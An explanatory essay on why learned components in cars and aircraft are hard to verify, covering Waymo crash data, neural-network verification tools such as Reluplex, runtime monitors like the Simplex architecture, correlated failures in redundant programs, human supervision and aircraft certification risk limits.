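A serious software fault could barely change Waymo's overall safety figures. If a fault had caused twenty more crashes that injured children near schools by June 2026, the total would have risen from about 183 injury crashes to 203, and the reported reduction would have fallen from 82 per cent to 80. Nearly half of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided are collisions at intersections, and an improvement that large can hide poor performance elsewhere.

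*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, examines 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or fired an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in most of the rest somebody else also ran into it. When Waymo's cars did contribute, their usual mistake was stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to drive on, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got round it, but a fifth, an SUV, collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, and two people in it complained of back pain.

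That crash would not count in Waymo's comparison, because nothing touched the Waymo. Police data on human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles, so the omission biases the comparison only if driverless cars cause this kind of crash unusually often. An error can also recur many times before it hurts anyone. Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, but this affects the crash rate only when a car hits a child. A fleet running the same software can repeat the mistake in every city where it operates, while a human driver with the same habit endangers one bus route.

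## Why are learned components harder to check than written software?

Engineers check written aircraft software by documenting what it must do, tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and running tests until they have exercised all of the code. All three steps work less well for a learned component. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) compared the aviation standards for systems, software and hardware with the way engineers build such components. They concluded that the standards do not directly apply, because data specify the component's behaviour, its outputs are uncertain, and inspecting its internals reveals little.

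### Nobody can fully specify a runway

A requirement for written software might be that a warning sounds below 500 feet. No engineer can write a comparable rule for which arrangements of pixels show a runway. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, list this obstacle first in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

Researchers who need a definition choose a workable one. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) trained a network to decide whether a picture contains a runway. A picture counted as positive if the runway occupied more than 25 pixels and as negative if it occupied less than one. The paper left out pictures in between to separate the two classes more clearly. This is reasonable for an experiment on verification methods, but a runway passes through all those sizes as an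 aircraft approaches it, and those pictures are probably the hardest to classify.

The term "pedestrian" has similar gaps. Uber's system in Tempe kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle, and a written definition would also have to cover a child in a toy car and a worker half inside a manhole. The people who label the training images decide such cases one at a time and don't always agree.

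### Tracing and coverage

Reviewers can also trace written code back to its requirements, and code that matches no requirement may do something nobody intended. In a pedestrian detector with a million weights, no reviewer can point to the ones that implement "detect people in dark coats". It is also hard to tell whether some weights respond to an irrelevant feature, such as street lamps that happened to be near most of the pedestrians in the training pictures.

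Research on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what a network's internal values represent, may restore part of this link. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to a network that locates key points of a runway. The paper separates internal features that carry the runway's geometry from those that reflect incidental style. If the separation is reliable, engineers could check that the estimated position depends on the shape of the runway rather than the colour of the grass. They still could not trace each requirement to particular weights.

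Coverage measures fail for neural networks. A written program might contain the instruction "if there is a pedestrian, brake". If no test includes a pedestrian, a coverage tool shows the testers that the braking instruction never ran. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A pedestrian detector could therefore reach full coverage with one picture of an empty road, without ever being tested on a pedestrian.

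### Rare cases and unfamiliar places

Without a specification, a component has to learn what to do from its training pictures, which rarely include the strangest situations. If an overturned lorry appears in one road picture in a million, a random collection of a million pictures has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Even if it contains one, that picture has only a millionth of the weight in the average error that the training program minimises. Engineers can add staged or simulated pictures of overturned lorries, but only if somebody has thought of that situation.

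*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a measured example of distribution shift, in which two Romanian researchers trained networks on German traffic signs and then tested them on signs from two other countries.

| Network | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 96.45% correct | 88.17% | 81.50% |
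| Smaller | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |

The comparison excluded every type of sign that does not exist in Germany, so unknown types do not explain the drop in accuracy. The larger network's error rate rose from about 3.6 per cent in Germany to 18.5 per cent in China. A carmaker choosing between the two networks by their German scores would have picked the one that did worse in China.

### Confident errors in every copy

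A wrong output would do less harm if the network also reported low confidence in it. Luettig and colleagues built an aircraft system called ADIMA that uses the relation between a device's voltage and current to identify which device is plugged into the electronics. They designed it for coloured LEDs in cabin and emergency lighting. If ADIMA mistakes another device for an LED and switches it on, this could start a fire, so they classed the failure as catastrophic.

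ADIMA's network computes a score z for each colour and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j).

The probabilities always add up to one, so "none of these" is not a possible answer. If somebody plugs in a motor and the scores are, to invent some numbers, 8 for red, 2 for green and 1 for blue, the output is "red" with a probability of 99.7 per cent. A pedestrian detector can assign an equally high probability to a shape being a shadow. ADIMA therefore includes a second network that checks whether the measurements resemble the training data.

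Every copy of a network also makes the same error. If a collision-avoidance network gave bad advice in a certain type of encounter, every aircraft carrying it would have the same fault, possibly including both aircraft in the encounter. In written software, the remedy for shared faults is to develop separate versions independently. This may help less with networks, because two networks trained on the same data may both fail in situations missing from that data.

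### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Mathematicians can still prove some things about a trained network, because it is a fixed function. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified avionics had enough memory. They then trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. The table therefore gave the networks a reference with the intended answer for each situation, which a pedestrian detector lacks.

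*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined a prototype of these networks. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It recommends the one with the lowest score.

Each network has 300 nodes. A node adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and passes on max(0, z), a rule called ReLU. If we fix the sign of z at every node, the network is linear, and standard methods can answer questions about it quickly. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

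The Reluplex program searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the conditions of a property but produces a forbidden output. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. Reluplex starts with values that may break the ReLU rule at some nodes and repairs them one at a time. If a node keeps needing repair, the program splits the problem into two cases, one with z positive and one with z negative. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, so the property holds for every input in the stated range. In practice, the program often had to split the problem at only about a tenth of the nodes.

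| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | proved for all |
| Distant and much slower aircraft: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
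| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated |

Testers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but only the proofs could rule out a bad answer between two tested points. The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which made the property too strict in this case. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

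Even a proved property covers only the advice given at one moment, but avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advice and movements. A 2022 conference paper, cited in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), checked the early networks together with the aircraft's movement and described them as "unsafe" in its title.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

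Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is *NP-complete*. This means that anyone with a counterexample can quickly confirm it by running the network, but no known method is guaranteed to find one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which mathematicians already knew to be NP-complete, into a neural network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "not c" with 1 − c. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU node is enough to compute

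y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If at least one of the three entries is 1, y is 1; otherwise, y is 0. The network then adds up the y values of all n clauses. The total can reach n only if some choice of letters satisfies every clause. (A few extra nodes force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.) A program that could always determine quickly whether the total can reach n could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

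Like Rice's theorem, this result is about the general case, so a particular network may still be easy to check. But it is a good reason not to expect a tool that is fast on every network.

### Progress since 2017

The tools have become much faster on ACAS Xu. Reluplex needed about four and a half days for the 41 proofs in the second row of the table. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool an extended set of 186 questions about the same networks, with 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered all of them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

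The best tools now compute bounds on each node's output and split cases only where the bounds are too loose. Suppose a tiny network outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and we want to prove that the output stays below 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each term is at most 1, so the first bound on the output is 2, which is too loose. If x is at least 0, the second term is 0 and the output is at most 1. The same holds for negative x with the terms reversed, so one split completes the proof.

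Pictures are much harder to check because every pixel is an input. The competition's object-detection task uses 52 × 52 pixel images and replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one. The competition's vision transformers, a type of network common in modern image recognition, have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. One task uses a network with 138 million weights, but some of its questions concern changes to a single pixel. On a new set of 60 difficult questions about image classifiers, the best tool answered 63 per cent.

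Eight teams entered the 2025 competition for tools that verify neural networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven entered in 2026. More tools have not removed the trade-off between certainty and network size. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a comparison of verification methods for aircraft collision avoidance, which found none that was both scalable and complete (guaranteed to reach an answer).

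The tools can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of them gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. Rounding is one source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. For this reason, Reluplex did not guarantee correct results. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

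### Proofs about small changes

Most of the image questions concern *local robustness*. A network is locally robust around a picture x if it gives the same label to x and to every picture x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel. In the transformer task, ε is 1/255, one step of brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

A colour picture of a pedestrian measuring 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each can go up one step, down one step or stay the same, there are about 3³⁰⁷², or more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵, possible pictures. A proof covers all of them, which no test could do. But they all look like the original to a person, and the proof does not cover the same pedestrian in fog, from behind or in a different coat.

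A proof of robustness also has the same weakness as Levy and Perl's proposed certificate, since it shows that a label is stable but not that it is correct. A network that misses a man in a dark coat may be robust around his picture, which means it would also miss him in slightly altered versions of that picture.

Researchers have tried more realistic changes. One competition task covers all the pixel changes that a small camera movement can cause, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another task uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. Verification tools can then prove that the classifier handles all of these versions, but somebody has to show separately that the generator produces the variations that occur in real life.

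### Generalisation bounds

A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on the data its makers have. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to provide such bounds, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The simplest kind covers every network that the training program could have produced. If there are N possible networks and n training pictures, then with probability 1 − δ

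true error ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The larger traffic-sign network has about 1.77 million two-valued weights and 2,368 ordinary ones. With 32 bits for each ordinary weight, ln N is about 1.28 million. The German collection has roughly 39,000 training pictures, so the square root comes to about 4, and the formula guarantees only that the error rate is below 400 per cent. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take 6.4 billion pictures. Mathematicians have found much tighter bounds for some networks, but these are still far above the failure rates that safety-critical roles require.

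A separate test set gives a tighter bound on the error rate, because the developers settle on the network before they use the test pictures, so the ln N term drops out. With about 12,600 German test pictures and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 1.1 percentage points, so the true error rate should be at most about 4.7 per cent.

In China it was 18.5 per cent. Neither kind of bound applies there, because both assume that new pictures come independently from the same source as the old ones, and Chinese roads are a different source. The bounds also limit only an average, so a network can satisfy them and still fail on every picture of some rare situation.

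### Covering the operating conditions

Another approach is to show that the tests reach every part of the operational design domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. They divided each condition into bins: 100 for the difference in height, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed and 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest. A full grid of these four conditions has

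100 × 32 × 32 × 60 ≈ 6.1 million cells.

The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work. Even if each row fell in a different cell, more than two thirds of this grid would be empty. Their method removes impossible or harmless combinations, such as a large height difference just before the closest approach, which reduced the space to cover by roughly 60 per cent. It also lists the cells that still need a test.

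The saving is useful, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Adding one more condition with ten bins would leave four times as many cells as before the reduction. The method also counts a cell as covered after a single test, but a network can behave well at one point in a cell and badly at another. Stefani and colleagues accept this, and call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour rather than a guarantee.

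A few numbers describe a collision-avoidance encounter fairly well, but nobody has a complete list of conditions to divide into bins for a street scene. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts can often state the range of each condition but find it almost impossible to define in advance how complex conditions such as weather interact. They propose deriving the operational domain from recorded data instead.

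Their method places a bell-shaped function around each recorded point i, which gives any new point x a closeness α_i(x) between 0 and 1. It combines these into

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − α_i(x)),

and counts x as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a chosen threshold. If a new situation has a closeness of 0.5 to one recorded flight and 0.4 to another, and almost none to the rest, α is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. To set the width of each bell, the method assumes that conditions vary independently of one another within a small neighbourhood. Developers must also know which recorded points belong to the domain. The result describes where the system has operated, and engineers still have to show that it works correctly there.

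### Do more capable models solve the problem?

A more capable network makes fewer errors, and if it made few enough, the difficulty of checking it would matter less. Common test scores are a long way from this level. Suppose a detector processes ten pictures a second and gets 99 per cent of them right. It makes 36,000 decisions an hour, of which 360 are wrong. Most do no harm, because the next picture corrects them, so suppose that only seven errors in a row cause a disaster. If errors were independent, this would happen about

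36,000 × 0.01⁷ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour,

which is better than aviation's limit of once in a billion hours. But consecutive pictures show nearly the same scene. If each error has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another in the next picture, runs of at least seven errors occur about 19 times an hour. The test score is 99 per cent in both cases.

At 25 miles per hour, such a detector would process roughly 130 billion pictures over the distance American drivers covered per death in 2013. Raising its score from 99 to 99.99 per cent would improve safety by removing 99 of every 100 errors, but about 13 million errors would remain over that distance.

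Larger networks can also be harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for two classifiers of small everyday pictures, one a wider version of the other. The wider network classified more test pictures correctly (85.4 per cent against 83.5), but the best tool could prove a correct and robust label for fewer pictures (60.3 per cent against 66.0). The tool ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of pictures for the wider network, against 6.6 per cent for the other. If all the unfinished cases were robust, the wider network would have more correct and robust labels, so it may be the better network even though its makers can prove less about it. Two similar comparisons showed much smaller differences.

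AI may also help with the checking. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code from a person's instructions. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it in the main part of the competition. One of its developers is also an organiser, but anyone can rerun the published tasks. Better tools of this kind could make larger proofs possible, but they would not solve the problem of how to define a pedestrian.

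End-to-end driving models, the most ambitious learned components on the road, turn camera images directly into steering and braking. Luettig and colleagues describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving as a significant step toward such a model. An end-to-end model can learn from human driving in situations for which nobody wrote rules, and it avoids some programmers' mistakes, such as Uber's decision to erase an object's history whenever its label changed. But the NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's system recorded a label and a predicted path at each step. Developers can train an end-to-end model to display labels, but the displayed label need not be what determined the steering.

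Tesla's crash data has gaps, so public figures do not yet show how reliable these models are without supervision. Waymo's much fuller record reflects the performance of the whole system, including several kinds of sensor and limits on where the car may drive, so it doesn't show how often any single network is wrong.

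## How can a system be built so that one wrong output does not kill?

A wrong output from a learned component does harm only if the rest of the system acts on it. Engineers cannot remove every error from such a component, but they can add a backup that catches errors before they cause a system failure. The backup works badly if it fails in the same situations as the component.

### A complex controller and a simple one

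The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper. It pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a faster one. They run the fast program first, and allow it to rearrange the items but not to add, delete or alter any. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

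No such check exists for most steering and braking commands, because there is no quick way to tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex therefore checks something weaker, namely whether the simple controller could still rescue the system afterwards. In a car, each cycle might go like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as continuing at 40 mph.
2. A *runtime monitor* predicts the car's position and speed after it has carried out the command for one cycle.
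3. The monitor calculates whether the simple controller, which just brakes hard, could still stop the car in time from there.
4. If it could, the car carries out the command. Otherwise the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller brakes.

The monitor has to act before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. For a car at speed v that brakes at a rate a after a delay τ, with an obstacle at distance d, the condition for safety is

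vτ + v²/2a < d.

At 40 mph, with hard braking of 7 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car needs about 26 metres to stop, so the monitor must intervene before the obstacle is that close. On ice, where the brakes might manage only 2 m/s², the car needs about 84 metres. A monitor that assumes a dry road will intervene far too late on ice, even if programmers have proved its code correct.

The monitor therefore needs data on where the obstacles are, how the car is moving and how hard it can brake. Sha adds that the monitor and the simple controller must always run on time, and that faults in the complex controller must not be able to corrupt them, for instance by overwriting their memory.

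Designers also have to work out the full set of situations from which the simple controller can recover. For complicated machines, they often use a smaller set with a simple shape, such as an ellipsoid. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the check then needs little computation but is too cautious, so the monitor takes control in situations where it doesn't need to.

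Needless interventions can lead people to disable a safety system or delay its response. Since 2014, some F-16 fighters have carried a monitor that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a tight turn and fallen more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. But its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. They had asked test pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to set the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Uber had also delayed its cars' emergency braking because it feared false alarms.

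### Safety nets

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a 2026 aviation proposal, applies where engineers already know the correct output for every input. It deals with two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. As with ACAS Xu, a large table holds the correct advice for each situation on a grid, and neural networks compress the table.

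The developers train the networks on the whole table and then run them on every grid point. Wherever a network's advice differs from the table's, they store the table's advice in a much smaller table, the *safety net*. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point, although a less accurate network needs a larger safety net.

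| System | Grid points | Network correct | Network and safety net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left or right | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 megabytes |
| Climb or descend | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 223 megabytes |

An uncompressed system would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes. Full-scale versions would be much larger than these two systems, which their designers simplified by, for example, fixing both aircraft's speeds in the turning system.

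The guarantee covers only the grid points. Real situations fall between them, and the system rounds each one to the nearest point. An earlier design from 2021 had a proof of agreement over whole regions between the points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. The original table could also be wrong, so learning every scenario does not ensure accurate outputs in the real world, although the paper claims it does.

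### Why perception is the hard case

A safety net cannot correct a pedestrian detector, because nobody has a table of every street scene with the right answer for each. Simplex has a different problem. The F-16's monitor gets the height of the ground from a stored map, but a car's monitor has to detect the pedestrians. If it relies on the same network that missed the man in the dark coat, it will calculate that the road is clear and approve the command to drive on.

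*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier driving monitors mostly check for collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. It adds checks on whether a command would prevent the car from completing its route. All such checks depend on an accurate picture of the surroundings.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety layer whose monitor has a simpler task than the learned detector. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know which space is occupied, but not by what. The monitor can therefore find obstacles from the geometry of lidar measurements, without learning from examples. It separates points on the ground from points above it, then groups those above the ground into objects. If the learned detector has missed an object that the car might hit, the safety layer intervenes.

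The researchers could analyse this program well enough to state when it detects an obstacle. In their simplest illustration, it detects anything at distance x whose height is at least

ax + b,

where a and b depend on the lidar. Suppose, to invent some values, that a is 0.002 and b is 2 centimetres. The program then detects a 10-centimetre obstacle up to 40 metres away. With the brakes and delay assumed above, a car can stop within 40 metres from about 50 mph, so that becomes its speed limit. A requirement on perception has turned into a number that a regulator can check.

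The changing labels at Tempe would not have affected such a program, though it would still have had to determine that the woman might enter the car's lane. The guarantee holds only under stated conditions, for example that data between the layers always arrive fresh and on time. The researchers tested the detection program on real sensor data, but they tested the car's response to missed obstacles in simulation, using errors they inserted themselves. The program also does not identify objects, so it cannot account for a child being more likely than a bollard to run into the road.

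### Multiplying two small numbers

Suppose that a learned detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and that a monitor, tested on its own, misses one in 10,000. The chance that both miss the same pedestrian is

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the detector has missed).

Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a separate monitor misses one in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 of cases, or one in 10 million. But if the monitor misses 1 per cent of the pedestrians that the detector misses, the rate is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is 100 times as many.

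Suppose a detector misses 10,000 of 10 million pedestrians and its monitor misses 1,000. If their errors are independent, about one pedestrian gets past both. If 100 get past both, perhaps because both have trouble in heavy rain, the pair is a hundred times more dangerous, although the monitor's overall test score is the same.

Tests long enough to reveal the overlap between programs' failures are rarely practical. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if two failed together once in 10 million hours, a century-long test would probably show no joint failures, and the testers might conclude that the programs were independent.

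### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the 1980s, many engineers hoped that versions of the same program written by separate teams would fail independently. The system would run all the versions and take the majority answer, a method called *N-version programming*. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

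Students at two universities on opposite sides of the United States wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it had passed 200 tests, which were different for each program. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

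Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 such shared failures would be expected.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and checked for only one. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Shared teaching does not explain the result well, since their early analysis found that every common fault involved programs from both universities.

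Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected. They said the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiment had found very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson wrote that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' studies that reported failure rates. They pointed out that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. According to the reply, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* also rejected independence, after a NASA-led group tested 20 programs written by a method close to the critics'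 own.

The reply is convincing on independence, but voting still reduced failures in the experiment. The programs failed on average in about seven cases in 10,000, while groups of three that voted failed in about four in 100,000, a rate roughly 17 times lower. Anyone who assumed independence would have predicted a failure rate of about one in a million for these groups and overestimated the benefit by a factor of nearly 40. The programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

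### Separately trained models

Neural networks don't confuse angles with cosines, but they can share difficulties for a similar reason. In 1985 the researchers Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this mathematically. Let θ be the chance that a newly developed version fails in a given situation, and let it vary from one situation to another. For two versions developed without any contact,

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

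The variance is zero only if every situation is equally difficult. The hypothetical pedestrian detector in the discussion of distribution shift missed only 0.5 per cent of pedestrians overall, but 20 per cent of the few in dark clothes at night. If a second network has the same weakness, the two will miss the same pedestrian in about one case in 1,250, even if their errors are independent within each group. If their errors were independent overall, this would happen in only one case in 40,000.

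Training a second network from a different random starting point therefore helps less than expected from the networks' individual scores. Using different training pictures may help more, and using a different kind of sensor may help even more, because lidar can detect a person whose dark coat hides them from a camera. But dense fog can affect both sensors.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting again with many versions of a program, because language models have made code cheap to write. Versions from one language model may contain the same mistakes, and Knight and Leveson's test is a good way to measure how often they fail on the same input.

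### Unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data, as the second network in the ADIMA lighting system does. It might measure how far the network's internal values are from those the training images produced, or check whether several networks disagree. If the input is too unlike the training data, the system ignores the main network's answer and switches to a safer fallback.

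Someone has to decide how unusual a picture must be to trigger an alarm. A check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary pictures will raise 360 false alarms an hour in a car that processes ten pictures a second. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the system acts, but this delays its response in a real emergency.

The measure of how unusual an input is can also be wrong. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models to estimate how probable a picture was. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. A familiar-looking input can also produce an error. The system may miss a man in a dark coat on an ordinary street, and he may take up so little of the picture that the scene as a whole looks normal.

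### When stopping is not safe

A monitor that detects a problem needs a safe action to fall back on. Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. This is a good use of two programs, because the system does not have to work out which one is right. The method still fails if both give the same wrong answer.

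Cars can usually stop, but aeroplanes in flight cannot. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe place as a fallback for fixed-wing aircraft, and a safe orbit for spacecraft. Circling is only temporary, since the aircraft must land before it runs out of fuel. In medicine, a morphine pump can safely stop in many emergencies, but a ventilator that stops may kill the patient.

Even a car can stop safely only in some places. The Waymo that halted in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge was stationary when the vehicles behind it crashed. Stopping on a level crossing or in a tunnel filling with smoke would be worse. The car may have to drive on to a safer place, but that requires working perception, which may be what failed. Designers can keep a separate sensor and a simple controller in reserve, but this fallback must then work in traffic, which makes it harder to verify.

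### Human supervisors

Many systems rely on a person as the last safeguard. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often goes wrong. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. The operator also loses skill without practice, yet has to take over in the most difficult situations.

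Later experiments support the concern about attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), had people carry out simulated flying tasks while an automated system checked for engine faults. Participants whose automation had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. People did well when monitoring was their only task. This suggests that the problem was attention more than eyesight or understanding, although laboratory sessions are much shorter than months of uneventful driving.

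Drivers also need time to take over. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that drivers in a simulator took from about two seconds to more than 25 to resume control when asked to do so in non-urgent conditions. People react faster in emergencies, but a designer who plans for the average driver leaves slower ones without enough time.

A better component can therefore make its human backup less reliable. Suppose a car's dangerous errors fall from one in 1,000 situations to one in 10,000, but the supervisor, who now sees fewer of them, misses 50 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The rate of uncaught errors stays at one in 20,000 situations. The operator at Tempe was looking at her phone, but attentive supervisors also make mistakes, as when a remote assistant in Austin gave a Waymo the wrong answer.

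One way around Bainbridge's problem is to have a person operate the vehicle while a machine monitors. Automatic emergency braking and the F-16's monitor both work this way. When the student pilot passed out in 2016, his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to pull up. The student could not hear him, but the monitor pulled the aircraft up without any action from the student.

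## How does aircraft certification treat failures it cannot rule out?

Backups make a wrong output less likely to kill someone, but somebody still has to decide when the remaining risk is small enough. For airliners, regulators made that decision in section 25.1309 of the rules for large aircraft, which is nearly the same in the United States and Europe. A manufacturer has to show that failures are rare, not impossible, and the limit is stricter for failures with worse consequences.

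### Severity and probability

The rule deals with *failure conditions*, which are effects on the aircraft and its occupants, such as losing all the wheel brakes on landing, whatever combination of broken parts causes them. Engineers go through the aircraft's functions one by one, ask what would happen if each stopped or went wrong without warning, and sort the resulting failure conditions by severity. EASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, publish guidance that assigns a number to each class of severity.

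| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

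To check a catastrophic condition, engineers draw a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to it, and calculate its probability from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an aircraft loses its brakes only if two hydraulic pumps fail, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If the crew confirm before every one-hour flight that both pumps work, the chance of losing both during the flight is

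10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

which is ten times better than the limit.

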